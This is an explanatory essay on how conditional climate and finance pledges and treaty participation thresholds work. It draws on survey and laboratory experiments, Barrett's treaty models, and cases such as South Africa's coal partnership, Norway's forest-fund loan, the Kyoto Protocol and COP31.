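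Europe asked for a lot in return for its extra ten percentage points of cuts, which amounted to about 560 million tons a year. To get from its 17% pledge to the 34% in the Commission's mix, the United States would have had to cut another 1,200 million tons, more than twice as much. Other countries' conditional cuts would have improved the deal, but the United States could not know which of them its own effort would trigger.

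Governments also need support at home, and a foreign offer might help create it. People could see that a better deal was available, or feel embarrassed that their country was doing less than another. Aklin and colleagues tested this in October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate summit, with at least 1,000 people in each of ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia.

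In the first experiment, people read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30% on average by 2030 and said how much their own country should promise. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge, which the researchers had tailored to their first answer, and answered again. The table shows the five versions for a person who had said 40%.

| Foreign pledge | Cut people then wanted at home, compared with the response to a flat 40% |
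|---|---|
| 30% | Lower |
| 30%, plus 10% if other countries agree to the same | Lower |
| 40% | (Basis for comparison) |
| 40%, plus 10% if other countries agree to the same | No higher |
| 50% | Slightly higher |

The conditional ten points had no positive effect. People responded less well to "30% plus 10%" than to a plain 40%, although the two could lead to the same cut. Whether they thought the foreign country was similar to their own made no consistent difference. The pooled results leave out Germany because of a coding error.

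In the second experiment, people chose which of two imaginary developing countries should get priority for climate aid. A country generally lost support if it made the last ten points of its pledge depend on receiving help, unless its unconditional pledge was already high.

In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They preferred a small total cut to be unconditional, but when the total cut was large, making the last ten points conditional raised support by around five percentage points. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters in the country that makes them. This would explain why governments keep making offers that do little abroad, because a leader can use the conditional part to show voters that they will not carry an unfair share.

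The first experiment is weaker evidence against conditional pledges than it looks. Respondents said what their country should promise, not whether it should accept a specific exchange. The foreign country's extra cut also required "other countries" to agree, so respondents couldn't assume that their own country's agreement would be enough. Offering them a definite deal, such as "they will do ten points more if we do", would be a fairer test of the pledges game theorists have in mind. The samples came from commercial online panels, which exclude people without internet access, and in India the survey was available only in English.

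### Do countries act conditionally at all?

Aklin and Mildenberger, two of the three researchers behind these experiments, had argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that weak climate policy is due to conflict within countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, rather than to free riding. On this view, a coal-producing country does little because its coal industry is powerful. It would still do little if every other country cut its emissions, so conditional pledges would address the wrong obstacle.

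Surveys give this view some support. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied public opinion in 26 countries in 2014. According to Aklin and colleagues' summary, people hardly reduced their support for climate action when other countries did too little, but wanted more action when others did more. If voters punished free riders by free riding themselves, their support should have fallen more when other countries did too little.

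Later studies had conflicting results. One found that people in Sweden and Norway cared about reciprocity while Americans and Canadians mostly did not. Another found some Americans who would cooperate only if others did, but almost no such people in China. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout reported in 2022 that the public in France, Germany, Britain and the United States wants other countries to reciprocate, mainly for reasons of fairness. The first experiment by Aklin and colleagues partly supports this, since people who read about a weak foreign pledge wanted smaller cuts at home than people who read about a matching one.

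Defenders of the free-riding explanation also reply, more basically, that it never predicted tit-for-tat behaviour. The selfish countries in the two-country game ignore each other's rates. Scott Barrett and Robert Stavins went further in 2003 and wrote that a country has less reason to cut emissions as others cut more. So finding that a country's policy does not follow its neighbours' does not show that free riding is absent. To show that, researchers would have to look at what the country does when its own action changes what others do, and a vague conditional pledge does not create that situation.

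There is less evidence on governments than on voters. Aklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rowan, which found that countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when the partners merely pledged more. This suggests that governments pay attention to each other but discount promises, which is a reason to base a trigger on laws. Canada's decision to tie its target to American legislation is a clearer case of a government acting conditionally, though its likely motive was partly domestic, to keep Canadian industry competitive with American industry.

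Both explanations can apply at once. In Australia, industry groups opposed a higher target by arguing that China, India and others had not done enough. Because the conditions were vague, they could make that argument for years. A precise trigger would have ruled out that argument once other countries had acted, but the industries would have been no less powerful and could still have lobbied to repeal the pledge.

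## Pledging money on condition that others pay

The European and Australian offers exchanged one country's emissions cuts for another's. Poorer countries often offer instead to cut emissions further if somebody else pays, and donors often promise money only if other donors pay too. These financial conditions still have to define what counts as payment, even though money looks easier to count than a "comparable" effort, because a government can announce a loan years before it lends anything, or take the money from another aid programme.

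### Targets that depend on foreign money

Under the Paris Agreement, many developing countries submit two targets. They promise to meet the first with their own resources, and the second, more ambitious target only if they receive foreign finance, technology or training. In *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2019) found such conditions in 136 of the 168 first-round pledges. They also found that the conditions were often vague. A country might ask for support without saying how much it needed, who should provide it or which emissions cuts the money would pay for.

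A donor cannot accept a conditional pledge that has no stated cost. The UN climate convention's first report on developing countries' needs, published in 2021, found 4,274 needs in the pledges of 153 countries. Only 78 countries had put a cost on any of them, for a total of almost $6 trillion up to 2030. For 89% of that sum, the countries did not say whether donors or they themselves should pay. Newer pledges still leave this partly open. According to TheCable, the countries that reported their financial needs by late 2025 put the total at nearly $2 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion for cutting emissions.

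The conditional targets would reduce emissions by less than the number of countries using them suggests. According to the convention's analysis of 154 countries' pledges, summarised in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), emissions would fall by 6% by 2035, or by 9% if the countries also meet their conditional targets. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in its 2025 assessment that unconditional pledges for 2030 would leave emissions 12 billion tons too high to meet the 2°C goal and 20 billion tons too high for 1.5°C. The Mail & Guardian reports that the conditional pledges would narrow each gap by only about 2 billion tons.

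Donors could therefore meet every condition and still leave most of the gap open, partly because the largest emitters, such as China and the EU, do not ask for money. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), even if countries carried out all conditional pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tons above a path that keeps warming below 2°C and 16 billion tons above the lowest path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

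New pledges of public money for developing countries fell by more than 70% in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). COP31, the annual UN climate conference, did little to reverse this and ended in Antalya on 22 November without an overall political agreement. Climate finance was among the main disputes (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Governments could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*), but they did promise a further $200 million to the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries (BusinessGreen, 2026, *COP31*). The countries' stated goal is to raise $1.3 trillion a year by 2035.

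A country with a conditional target can truthfully say that the money has not come, but donors can reply, also truthfully, that nobody told them what it would buy.

### South Africa's coal deal

A Just Energy Transition Partnership is an attempt to turn such a target into a deal between named parties. A group of richer countries offers a financing package to one coal-dependent country, which promises to move away from coal faster while protecting workers and mining towns.

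South Africa signed the first Just Energy Transition Partnership in November 2021. France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU offered $8.5 billion over three to five years. South Africa had recently promised to cut its emissions to between 350 and 420 million tons by 2030, and the money was meant to help it get as low in that range as possible.

According to South Africa's 2022 investment plan, the offer consisted of about $5.3 billion in loans on easy terms, $1.5 billion in commercial loans, $1.3 billion in guarantees and only about $330 million, or 4%, in grants. By the plan's estimate, the country needed about $98 billion over five years. The package therefore covered less than a tenth of the cost, and South Africa would have to repay most of the package.

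South Africa's state power company, Eskom, shut its old Komati coal plant in October 2022. The country was then having long daily blackouts, and Eskom later decided to keep three other old plants (Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina) running until 2030. The partnership had no schedule linking each plant to a sum of money, so nobody could say how much finance, if any, South Africa should lose because of the delay.

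The largest withdrawal of money came in March 2025, when the United States, a founding donor, left the partnership after a change of government, for reasons unrelated to coal plants. It cancelled $56 million in grants and $1 billion in possible investments. New donors had joined by then, and the remaining pledges came to about $12.8 billion. In June 2025 the Climate Investment Funds, which lend through development banks, approved a $500 million plan for South Africa despite the delay in closing coal plants.

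Keeping the coal plants open may well have been right for a country short of electricity. But a better contract could have allowed for that, for instance by releasing part of the money once new power lines and solar plants were running and the rest as each coal plant closed. Under the actual deal, each side could wait for the other without breaking a specific promise.

Norway's earlier agreement with Brazil was simpler. In 2008 Norway promised up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation in the Amazon, and it paid after satellite data showed that less forest was disappearing. This condition was easy to check, and Norway had paid the full amount by the end of 2015. It is harder to say how much forest the money saved, because deforestation had already been falling since 2004.

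### Norway's loan to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility

Norway has attached a different kind of condition to its latest forest pledge. Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) in November 2025 to pay countries that keep their tropical forests standing. Governments and private investors lend money to the fund, which invests it in securities. After paying its investors, the fund is to distribute the remaining returns to forest countries. The governments' money forms the "junior tranche", which takes the first losses.

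Norway offered the largest loan, up to $3 billion, to be paid out gradually until 2035 and repaid by 2075. The Norwegian Government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* lists four conditions:

- sponsor countries must raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026
- Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total
- the fund must be sustainable, with an acceptable level of risk for the Norwegian loan
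- the Norwegian parliament must approve.

The first two conditions contain a date and numbers, so they are far more precise than the European offer of 2007. They also interact. If the total is exactly $10 billion, Norway's 20% is $2 billion, and the total has to reach $15 billion for Norway to lend the full $3 billion.

Total commitments have not reached $10 billion. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) put them at $7.8 billion on 12 November 2026. Three days later, Canada offered up to C$560 million (about US$390 million), according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026). That took commitments past $8 billion, as Correio do Povo's *Canadá anuncia aporte de US$ 400 milhões a fundo de proteção* (2026) reports, with six weeks left before the deadline.

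The fund is further from its goal than it appears from these totals. The sums governments have announced add up to $8.2 billion only if Norway's loan is counted at the full $3 billion. The other sponsors have offered about $5.2 billion. Because Norway's loan is limited to 20% of the total lent, it can be at most a quarter of what the others lend.

| Others lend ($ billion) | Norway's limit at 20% | Total | Is the $10 billion condition met? |
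|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 | No, so Norway lends nothing |
| 7.9 | 1.98 | 9.9 | No, so Norway lends nothing |
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | Yes |
| 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | Yes |

On this reading the others are $2.8 billion short, whereas the headline total implies $1.8 billion. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, seems to read the terms the same way. At COP31 he offered up to $2 billion, or 20% of the initial $10 billion.

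Some of the other money is also conditional. Carbon Brief reports that Indonesia will invest its $1 billion once "Brazil moves forward with its own contribution". This condition should be easy to meet, because Brazil can act alone. But even if both countries pay, Norway's condition will remain unmet. *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion*, a critical article on reddmonitor, argued that the money announced at the launch was not the same as money committed, and that almost everything actually raised came from Brazil and Indonesia. Indonesia's statement at COP31 suggests that even this article overstated the amount raised.

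In the Norwegian Government's *Statement by the Prime Minister on the launch*, Støre justified the $10 billion minimum by arguing that a smaller fund could not both reward forest countries properly and be sustainable for its financiers. If he is right, lending to a smaller fund could waste the money, and Norway has good reason to wait.

The other terms leave Norway more freedom. It decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, so it could refuse to lend even if the total reached $10 billion. Usher (2025), in *OECD considers ODA-eligibility of giant Norwegian pledge to Brazil forest fund*, reports that half of the pledge is to come from Norway's existing rainforest programme, which could lose more than a third of its resources. A condition based on how much sponsors raise for one fund does not account for money moved from other forest work.

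At the launch, governments had announced about $5.5 billion, including $3 billion from Norway. The total from the other sponsors has roughly doubled in the year since. Norway's condition may have helped persuade them to lend, but Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada could each have had their own reasons. The incentive is also uneven. A loan that leaves the total just below $10 billion releases nothing from Norway, while the loan that takes it past that threshold releases $2 billion. Each sponsor would like its own loan to be the one that releases Norway's money, but a small early lender has no assurance that the total will reach the threshold.

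### The American limit on Global Fund contributions

The United States has attached a more gradual condition to its contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries. A law that Congress passed in 2003 limits American contributions to 33% of the total that all donors have given. The aim was to make other governments pay most of the cost.

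If the others give *X*, the most the United States can give is

American limit = (33/67) × *X*, or about 0.49*X*

The other donors must therefore give about $2.03 billion to release $1 billion of American money. In 2022 the United States pledged $6 billion for the following three years, which required $12.2 billion from the other donors. Pledges for that period eventually reached about $15.7 billion, including only $9.7 billion from the others. The table treats this three-year period on its own.

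| Others give ($ billion) | Americans may give | Fund receives | American pledge left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 0 |
| 9.7 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 8.7 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 1.7 |

For every dollar that other donors fall short, the Global Fund loses that dollar and another 49 cents from the United States. If the American pledge had worked like Norway's, with $12.2 billion from other donors as the minimum, the shortfall would have cost the fund the entire $6 billion in U.S. money.

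The real calculation is slightly different because the law counts payments actually made since 2004, including those from earlier periods. Early on, the limit led the United States to hold back about $88 million of its contribution for 2004 because the other donors had given too little. It paid the money the following year, after they had caught up. This is roughly how a conditional pledge should work, although nobody knows how much the others would have given without the limit.

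For another donor, the limit can work like a match. When the United States has more money ready than the limit allows it to give, an extra dollar from Germany brings the fund $1.49, so Germany pays 67 cents for each extra dollar the fund receives. If Congress approves less than the limit allows, Germany's extra dollar brings in no American money, and the law does not oblige Congress to approve more.

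Congress gave the limit an expiry date and renewed it several times, most recently until March 2025. At the fund's next pledging conference, in November 2025, the United States pledged $4.6 billion of the $11.3 billion total, or 41%. Under the old limit, the other donors' $6.7 billion would have allowed the United States to pay only $3.3 billion of its pledge.

### Experiments on matching gifts to charity

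Charities have tested matching far more rigorously than governments have. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American non-profit. A third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received a letter saying that another donor would match their gift, at a rate of one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The researchers assigned the letters at random, so differences in giving can be attributed to the offer.

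The offer of a match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money given per letter from 81 to 97 cents, not counting the match itself. But higher match rates worked no better than the lowest, even though a donor pays 50 cents for each dollar the charity receives under a one-to-one match and only 25 cents under a three-to-one match. In theory, as in Guttman's scheme, the rate should matter a great deal.

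One possible explanation is that people responded to the news that a large donor trusted the charity. In *Matched fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2011) separated this effect from the effect of the match. They ran an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for a children's programme. Some letters did not mention a large donor, some said that one had already given €60,000, and some said that this donor would use the money to match other people's gifts.

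| Letter | Average gift, without any match |
|---|---|
| No large donor | €74 |
| A donor has already given €60,000 | €132 |
| The donor adds 50 cents per euro | €101 |
| The donor adds one euro per euro | €92 |

The share of people who gave differed little between the letters. Since the large donor was willing to give the €60,000 anyway, the opera did best by simply announcing the gift. A match made people give less of their own money, perhaps because the charity could reach any given total with less from them.

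Two other experiments come closer to testing pledges that depend on what everybody gives. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) raised money for computers at the University of Central Florida. Contributions rose almost sixfold when their letters said that the university already had 67% of the cost instead of 10%. A promise to refund the gifts if the campaign missed its target raised contributions by only about a fifth. Anik, Norton and Ariely (2014) offered to match donations only if a certain percentage of other people gave too. People were most likely to commit to regular donations when that percentage was 75%. Conditions on what others give can therefore increase giving, but money already raised seems to increase it at least as much.

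These findings may not fully apply to governments. A household that gives $50 can hardly affect a charity's total, and it never learns what most other donors did. Norway and Germany negotiate with each other, can see each other's budgets and may hold back in the hope that the other will pay. A finance ministry may also respond to the price of giving more carefully than a person reading a fundraising letter. In the charity experiments, a reliable donor funded each match, whereas a government's offer may depend on the next election.

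The experiments still help test the assumptions behind a financial pledge. They show that a higher matching rate does not necessarily raise more money, and that making a large gift conditional can have a drawback even when the condition is met. They cannot show whether Canada or Britain would have lent more to the forest fund if Norway had paid its first $1 billion at the start.

### Which conditions released money

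The conditions that released money specified how much to pay for what had happened. Norway paid Brazil according to measured deforestation, and the limit on the American contribution rose with each dollar from other donors. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly pays the agreed extra cost for poorer countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Conditions became grounds for delay when they did not specify what each side would give, or when none of the money was due until a distant threshold was met. Most conditional targets under the Paris Agreement have no named donor and many have no price, so no one has a particular payment to withhold or release. South Africa's partnership had donors and a total but no agreed payment for each step. Norway's forest pledge has clear figures, but forest countries had received nothing from the fund by October 2026.

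Norway could have copied the American formula and lent 25 cents for every dollar from the others, up to $3 billion. With $5.2 billion from the others, it would now have to lend $1.3 billion, and the fund would have $6.5 billion, which is less than Støre thinks it needs. A strict minimum makes sense if a fund of that size would fail, but the minimum should be no higher than the smallest sum that works, and money above it can follow a formula.

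Norway could also have lowered the risk of starting small by placing its money in a separate, publicly visible account and taking it back if the others did not reach the minimum. That would have kept Norway's protection while giving other sponsors better evidence than an announcement. The deadline puts Norway in an awkward position. It became the fund's co-leader in 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins Brazil in leading innovative rainforest fund*. If the total is still short on 31 December, Norway must either withhold its loan from a fund it helps to lead or extend the deadline. Sponsors who expect an extension have little reason to hurry.

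## Setting how many must join before anyone is bound

Norway will lend to the forest fund only if sponsors together raise $10 billion. Most treaties have a similar participation threshold, usually a minimum number of countries. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a 2001 count in which almost all environmental treaties had one.

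A threshold protects countries that join early, because they are not bound until enough others have joined. It can also make each joiner pivotal, meaning that the treaty fails if that country stays out. But the last countries needed can then block the treaty or demand concessions for joining.

### Ten countries and three thresholds

Suppose ten identical countries are considering a treaty. Joining costs a country 3, and each member's action is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, including itself. Without a threshold, no country joins, because it would pay 3 and get back only 1. The table shows what happens if exactly as many countries join as the threshold requires.

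| Threshold | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| 10 | 7 | (none left outside) | 70 |

With a threshold of four and three countries already signed up, a fourth gains 1 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. A fifth would pay 3 for an extra benefit of 1, so it stays out. The threshold therefore sets the maximum number of members as well as the minimum. In this example it must be at least four, because three members would only break even.

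With a threshold of four, the six outsiders each gain four times as much as a member, so every country would rather stay out. In *Not it*, McEvoy points out that in theory players should hurry to opt out and leave the undecided to bear the cost. In his experiments, players were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more.

If one country will never join, a threshold of ten gives everybody nothing. With a threshold of seven, seven of the other nine can still join and gain 4 each, while the refuser and the two others gain 7 each. The best threshold is now nine, which gives the members 6 each and the refuser 9, for a total of 63. The refusal therefore reduces the group's total gain from 70 to 63 if the designer knows about it before setting the threshold, or to zero if the designer has already fixed the threshold at ten.

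A country may also pretend to be a refuser. The tenth country in the example would lose 7 by staying out, so its threat to stay out is weak if the others know its costs. If they don't, it can claim that joining would cost it 12 and ask for compensation. The other nine would gain 63 in total from its joining, so they may well pay.

### Why Barrett expects small or shallow treaties

In that example, the treaty's demands were fixed in advance. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) let the members decide how much to do and asked which treaties would last without outside enforcement. In his model, the members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Any country may join or leave, and a treaty is stable if no country gains by doing either.

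Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through the case of ten identical countries. Each country's payoff is

payoff = 10 × total cuts − 0.125 × (own cuts)²

A country acting alone cuts 40, while each member of a group of *s* countries cuts 40 × *s*, because the group counts the benefit to all its members.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total payoff |
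|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | (none) | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 7 | 280 | 11,000 | 20,600 | 138,800 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | (none) | 200,000 |

The stable treaty has three members. If one of four members leaves, it saves 3,000 in costs and loses only 2,400 in benefits, so it is better off leaving. The benefits fall because the leaver lowers its own cut from 160 to 40 and the other three lower theirs from 160 to 120 each. If one of three members leaves, it saves 1,600 and loses 1,600, so it gains nothing. The three-member treaty achieves only 12% of the possible gain.

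When a member leaves, the others punish it only by doing what then suits them best, which is to cut somewhat less. In a large group, the leaver loses little from this compared with what it saves. The stable number of members ranges from none to all, depending on the shape of costs and benefits. But when many countries share a problem, Barrett finds that a large treaty can last only if full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve anyway. In his 1994 article, he reached a similarly gloomy result with a second model, in which the countries meet repeatedly and can threaten only punishments that they would not later want to renegotiate.

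### What a threshold adds, and how it can fail

If Barrett's ten countries agree that their treaty binds nobody unless all ten join, a country that refuses gets 3,800 instead of 32,600, so it prefers to join and get 20,000. Thresholds of four and seven work the same way, since members would get 5,600 and 11,000 respectively, both more than 3,800.

A threshold deters free riding only if it is hard to change. If one country refuses to join, the other nine get 3,800 each by giving up and 16,600 each by going ahead without it, so they have a strong reason to lower the threshold. A country that foresees this may hold out in the hope of getting 32,600.

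Most thresholds also apply only to a treaty's start. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A country whose membership was needed to bring a treaty into force may therefore be able to leave without ending it. If drafters want the threshold to keep members in, they have to include a provision for this in the treaty.

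*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a three-stage game to analyse whether countries hoping to free ride would accept such a rule. The countries first agree unanimously on a minimum, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they choose their policies. In equilibrium they adopt a binding minimum, and some but not all of them sign.

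Barrett's figures suggest why a free rider might vote for a high minimum. A country that expects to stay outside gets 6,200 if three others cooperate and 32,600 if nine do. It would oppose a threshold of ten, because every country would then have to join. A country with no idea whether it will end up inside would care about the average payoff, which is highest at ten (20,000, compared with 18,200 at nine). The minimum that countries accept should therefore depend partly on how confident each is of staying outside.

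### Experiments with groups of four

People in laboratory experiments are less willing to let others free ride than these models assume. In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), groups of four played 20 rounds in Amsterdam. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points, or 0.65 in a second version.

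Before contributing, players said whether they wanted to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on whether to form it. A single no vote stopped it. Members split the organisation's cost of 2 points, and non-members could contribute whatever they liked.

| Result | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
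| Proposed organisations that went ahead | 43% | 61% |
| Share of these that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval when three players volunteered | 23% | 37% |
| Approval when all four volunteered | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution in groups that could not form organisations | 5.0 | 12.4 |

If players care only about their own points, three members are enough to make the organisation worthwhile in the first version and two in the second. The volunteers usually voted against organisations this small. With a return of 0.4, three members would each have earned about 23 points, while the outsider would have earned 44. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that people refuse to set up an organisation that lets someone free-ride, even when they would be better off with it.

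But volunteers sacrificed less than it seems by turning down a three-member organisation, because groups without an organisation still contributed an average of 4.2 points per player. This gave each player about 22.5 points, rather than the 20 they would keep in theory, where nobody contributes. A volunteer who voted no typically gave up less than one point in the first version and about five in the second. The groups also stayed together for all 20 rounds, so a no vote could put pressure on the fourth player to join next time.

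The experiments in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) help separate these motives. Players voted on a minimum before deciding whether to join, and no group met twice, so nobody could gain later by holding out. The minimum worked very well when the best result required everybody to join. When it required only some players, others often deliberately blocked a profitable group, so a dislike of free riders seems to be at least part of the reason.

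Gerber and colleagues compared thresholds directly, with 196 students in Hamburg who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player again had 20 points and a return of 0.4. If enough players joined, those who joined had to contribute all their points, without a second vote.

| Rule | All four bound | Three bound | Nobody bound | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | (not allowed) | 43% | 13.6 |
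| Three are enough | 9% | 35% | 56% | 9.3 |
| Four, but three are enough on a second try | 35% | 18% | 47% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold did not produce agreements more often, because fewer players volunteered when the group could manage without them. The difference in how often agreements formed was not significant, but contributions were clearly lower when three players were enough.

The third rule gives a group a fallback if somebody refuses. About a third of groups reached full agreement on the first try under this rule, compared with 57% when there was no second chance. The fallback then recovered most of the loss, and the remaining difference in contributions (12.4 with the fallback, 13.6 without) was not significant. The fallback therefore seems to protect a group against refusal with little loss in contributions. Its advantage may be understated here, because every player in the experiment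 was able to join. In a real negotiation, where one government may be certain to refuse, a strict requirement for unanimity would do much worse.

A rule requiring every party to join would also do worse in larger groups. If each party has an independent 95% chance of joining, all of them join 81% of the time in a group of four, 60% in a group of ten and only 10% in a group of 44. A threshold of seven out of ten would be met 99.9% of the time.

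Both laboratories enforced the promises, but Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated players in groups of five who could break theirs. Successful strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour. When the threshold was low, the surviving free riders were mostly players who never committed, whereas when it was high, they were players who committed and then contributed nothing. Fines for breaking a promise therefore worked best with high thresholds, although weak fines kept cooperation alive most easily at intermediate ones. If these simulations are a guide, a designer who raises the threshold should expect fewer people to stay out of the agreement and more to join and break their promises.

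### Refunds when a target is missed

In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute money, and the organiser collects or keeps it only if the promises reach a threshold amount by a deadline. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

Suppose a footbridge costs $700 and is worth $100 to each of ten neighbours. The organiser asks each to pledge $70, due only if all ten pledge. A neighbour who pledges gains $30 if the others do too and loses nothing if they don't. But a neighbour who expects the plan to fail has no reason to pledge, so it may fail only because people expect it to.

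In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises that if the target is missed, everyone who pledged will get a small bonus, say $5. A neighbour then does better by pledging, whether or not the others do. If all ten see this, they pledge, and the organiser never pays the bonus.

The bonus has less effect if the bridge costs only $490, so that seven contributions of $70 are enough. A neighbour who expects seven others to pledge can still use the bridge without paying. A refund removes the fear of wasting money, but people are still tempted to leave the cost to others unless every contribution is needed. This may partly explain why the promise of a refund raised gifts by only about a fifth in the University of Central Florida appeal.

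Ratifying a treaty with a threshold is a similar bet, since a government owes nothing until the treaty enters into force. But if the government has already closed a power station in preparation, nobody will compensate it when the treaty fails.

### What treaties have required

Some treaties set the threshold by the number of countries that join, and others by those countries' share of the problem, much as the interstate voting compact sets its threshold by electoral votes. Many treaties use both measures.

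| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone, 1987) | 11 countries with two thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 listed states | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
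| Doha Amendment, which extended Kyoto (2012) | Three quarters of Kyoto's members | 8 years |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 countries with 55% of world emissions | 11 months |

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each required ratification by 55 parties accounting for 55 percent of a specified total of emissions, but Paris took effect much faster. Paris let each country write its own target, so countries could join without committing to much, which fits Barrett's prediction that broad treaties tend to be shallow. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

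At first, no single country could block the treaty under Kyoto's second condition. The United States had the largest share of the industrialised countries' emissions, about 36%, but the other countries' 64% was enough without it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, Russia, with 17%, could block the treaty alone, because the others had only about 47%. Japan, with 8.5%, could block it with one small ally.

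Both countries benefited from this. At talks later in 2001, negotiators gave Japan generous credits for its forests and nearly doubled Russia's. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia would speed up ratification. By that autumn more than 120 countries had ratified, but they accounted for only 44% of industrialised countries' emissions. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

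Russia was the pivotal member, but its emissions were already far below its limit, so it didn't have to cut anything. The threshold determined whether the treaty took effect, but had no influence on how much its members did afterwards. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a draft paper on treaty design, compares members' emissions with those of similar non-members and finds no measurable effect of either Kyoto or Paris. Its explanation is that as more countries take part, any one country's effort becomes less likely to decide the outcome.

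Some governments also reacted to the American withdrawal as the Amsterdam volunteers did to a missing fourth player. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, who said in 2001 that he did not think Kyoto would "succeed without the United States". Australia announced the next year that it would not ratify, and it ratified only after a change of government in 2007. Most other industrialised countries ratified anyway.

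The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 states listed by name have joined, so any one of them can block it by refusing. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Russia, China and Britain wanted India, Pakistan and Israel on the list because a ban that left them free to test would be less useful. India objected to being listed and blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996, but India has never signed.

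The United States signed, but its Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and then withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was mirroring the American position. That left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing, although more than 170 countries had ratified. The treaty lets its members meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot lower the threshold.

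The ban has still had some effect. Its members pay for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after India and Pakistan did so in 1998. But the members have no right to demand an inspection on another country's territory until the treaty enters into force. A clause allowing the ratifying states to bring the treaty into force among themselves after, say, ten years would have given them that right. It would also have reduced the pressure on India, though that pressure achieved nothing.

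### Unanimity at COP31

The UN climate conferences use the strictest threshold of all. Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions, so a text passes only if no government formally objects. The Antalya Pact failed under this rule in November 2026. It was to be COP31's cover decision, the overarching text that records a conference's main political messages.

The Turkish and Australian presidency of COP31 proposed a pact without a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. According to Carbon Brief, the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. Euronews' headline, *COP31 climate talks fail after EU and others reject final deal* (2026), reports the rejection, but participants disagreed about who had caused the talks to fail.

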